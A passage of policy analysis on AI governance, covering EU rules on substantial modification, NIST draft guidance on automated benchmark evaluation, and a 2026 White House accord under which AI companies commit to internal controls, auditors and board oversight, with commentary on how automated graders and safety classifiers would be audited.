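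Abraham and Bucknall criticize European rules for often depending on terms like "material" change without clearly defining them. The European Commission does give an indicative computing-power threshold for substantial modification, but it applies mainly to fine-tuning. Rewriting a grader's prompt uses almost no computing power, so it would never reach such a threshold.

NIST, the US federal standards agency, published draft guidance on automated benchmark evaluations of language models in January 2026. The guidance is voluntary, so a vendor or developer has to follow it only if a contract requires it.

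#### The White House accord

President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the accord on 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as one page long and deliberately light-touch, and quotes Trump calling it "morally binding". Each company promises internal controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent committee of its board. The outside auditor or evaluator is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

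The White House announced the accord's first dates on 3 December, after a meeting with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that no deadline applies to the auditors' own work.

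Automated graders are an obvious way to do the "monitoring" and "detection" that the auditors will assess, but "as intended" has no clear meaning for a grader unless someone has written down what it should achieve. For example, a classifier that catches 40% of attempts to get help with a cyberattack is operating as intended if that was the company's target. The minimum standards are the natural place for such targets, but they are due a month after the auditors, so the first auditors may start before the standards exist. The auditors could use that month to ask each company which graders its controls depend on and when anyone last measured their errors.

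The auditor's job also needs a clearer definition. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", but the accord calls for an assessment of whether the company's monitoring works. An auditor who did both would be checking their own work, so the contract should have the company do the daily monitoring and the auditor test it.
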